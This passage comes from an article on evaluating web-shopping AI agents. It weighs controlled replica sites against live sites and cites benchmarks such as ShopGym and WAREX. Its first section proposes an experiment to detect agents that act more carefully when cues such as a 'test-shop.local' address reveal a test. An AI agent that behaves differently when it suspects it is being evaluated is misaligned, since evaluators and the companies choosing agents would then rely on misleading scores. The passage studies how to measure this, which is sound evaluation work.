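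ShopGym, WAREX, RealGUINoise and StressWeb weren't designed to detect this. In ShopGym, GPT-5 had similar success rates and run lengths on real shops and copies, which suggests that it worked in much the same way on both. But those were ordinary shopping tasks, with no temptation or trick that might have revealed a difference in behaviour.

A direct test would keep the pages the same and change only the clues that the site isn't real. Half of the runs would use a realistic address and shop name, and the other half an address such as `test-shop.local` and a shop called "Demo Store". If the agent clears the newsletter box in 70 of 100 runs on the obvious test site and 50 of 100 on the realistic one, the clues have probably made it more careful. The traces can help explain such a difference, but an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers should use separate runs to ask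 the agent whether the site is real, since the question could make it suspicious.

If the two versions give the same result, the agent may have ignored the clues, or it may have recognised even the realistic version as a test.

### Do controlled sites sacrifice too much realism?

WAREX criticizes controlled sites, arguing that current benchmarks "give a false sense of reliability". They are designed as if the infrastructure never fails, nobody attacks the agent and pages stay the same. Developers who choose agents by their scores on these benchmarks may pick one that stops at the first error page.

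In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply that controlled and live tests complement each other, because the right amount of control depends on what researchers want to claim. To compare two models, researchers need to give both the same harness and matching conditions. Otherwise a slow server could decide which model wins. To compare complete agents, they can use live sites if all the agents get the same kinds of tasks, access, judging and budget. To test robustness, they should keep the agent fixed and vary the conditions according to a plan.

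Controlled tests have been compared with wind tunnels. Engineers test two wing shapes in the same airflow to see what the shape contributes, and they don't assume the result will hold in every kind of weather. The analogy works well for comparing models or page versions, but less well for the absolute success rate. Engineers have established how wind-tunnel measurements relate to flight, whereas the closest equivalent here for websites is a test on three shops.

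The reply also answers only part of the objection. A fair comparison under matched conditions can still lead a live shop to choose the wrong agent if the conditions leave out something that affects the agents differently, as the two phone agents with the same clean score illustrate. Zhu and colleagues would treat this as a question of robustness and ask researchers to state which conditions they tested. Stating the conditions makes the claim accurate, but a company choosing an agent still has to find out which conditions its customers meet.

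Neither controlled tests nor live tests alone can show how often a behaviour occurs in real use. A live test on 136 websites includes real pop-ups and delays, but researchers still chose the tasks and the sites. If customers mostly use agents to reorder the same few products from one shop, the success rate on a good replica of that shop may describe their experience better than the success rate across 136 sites.
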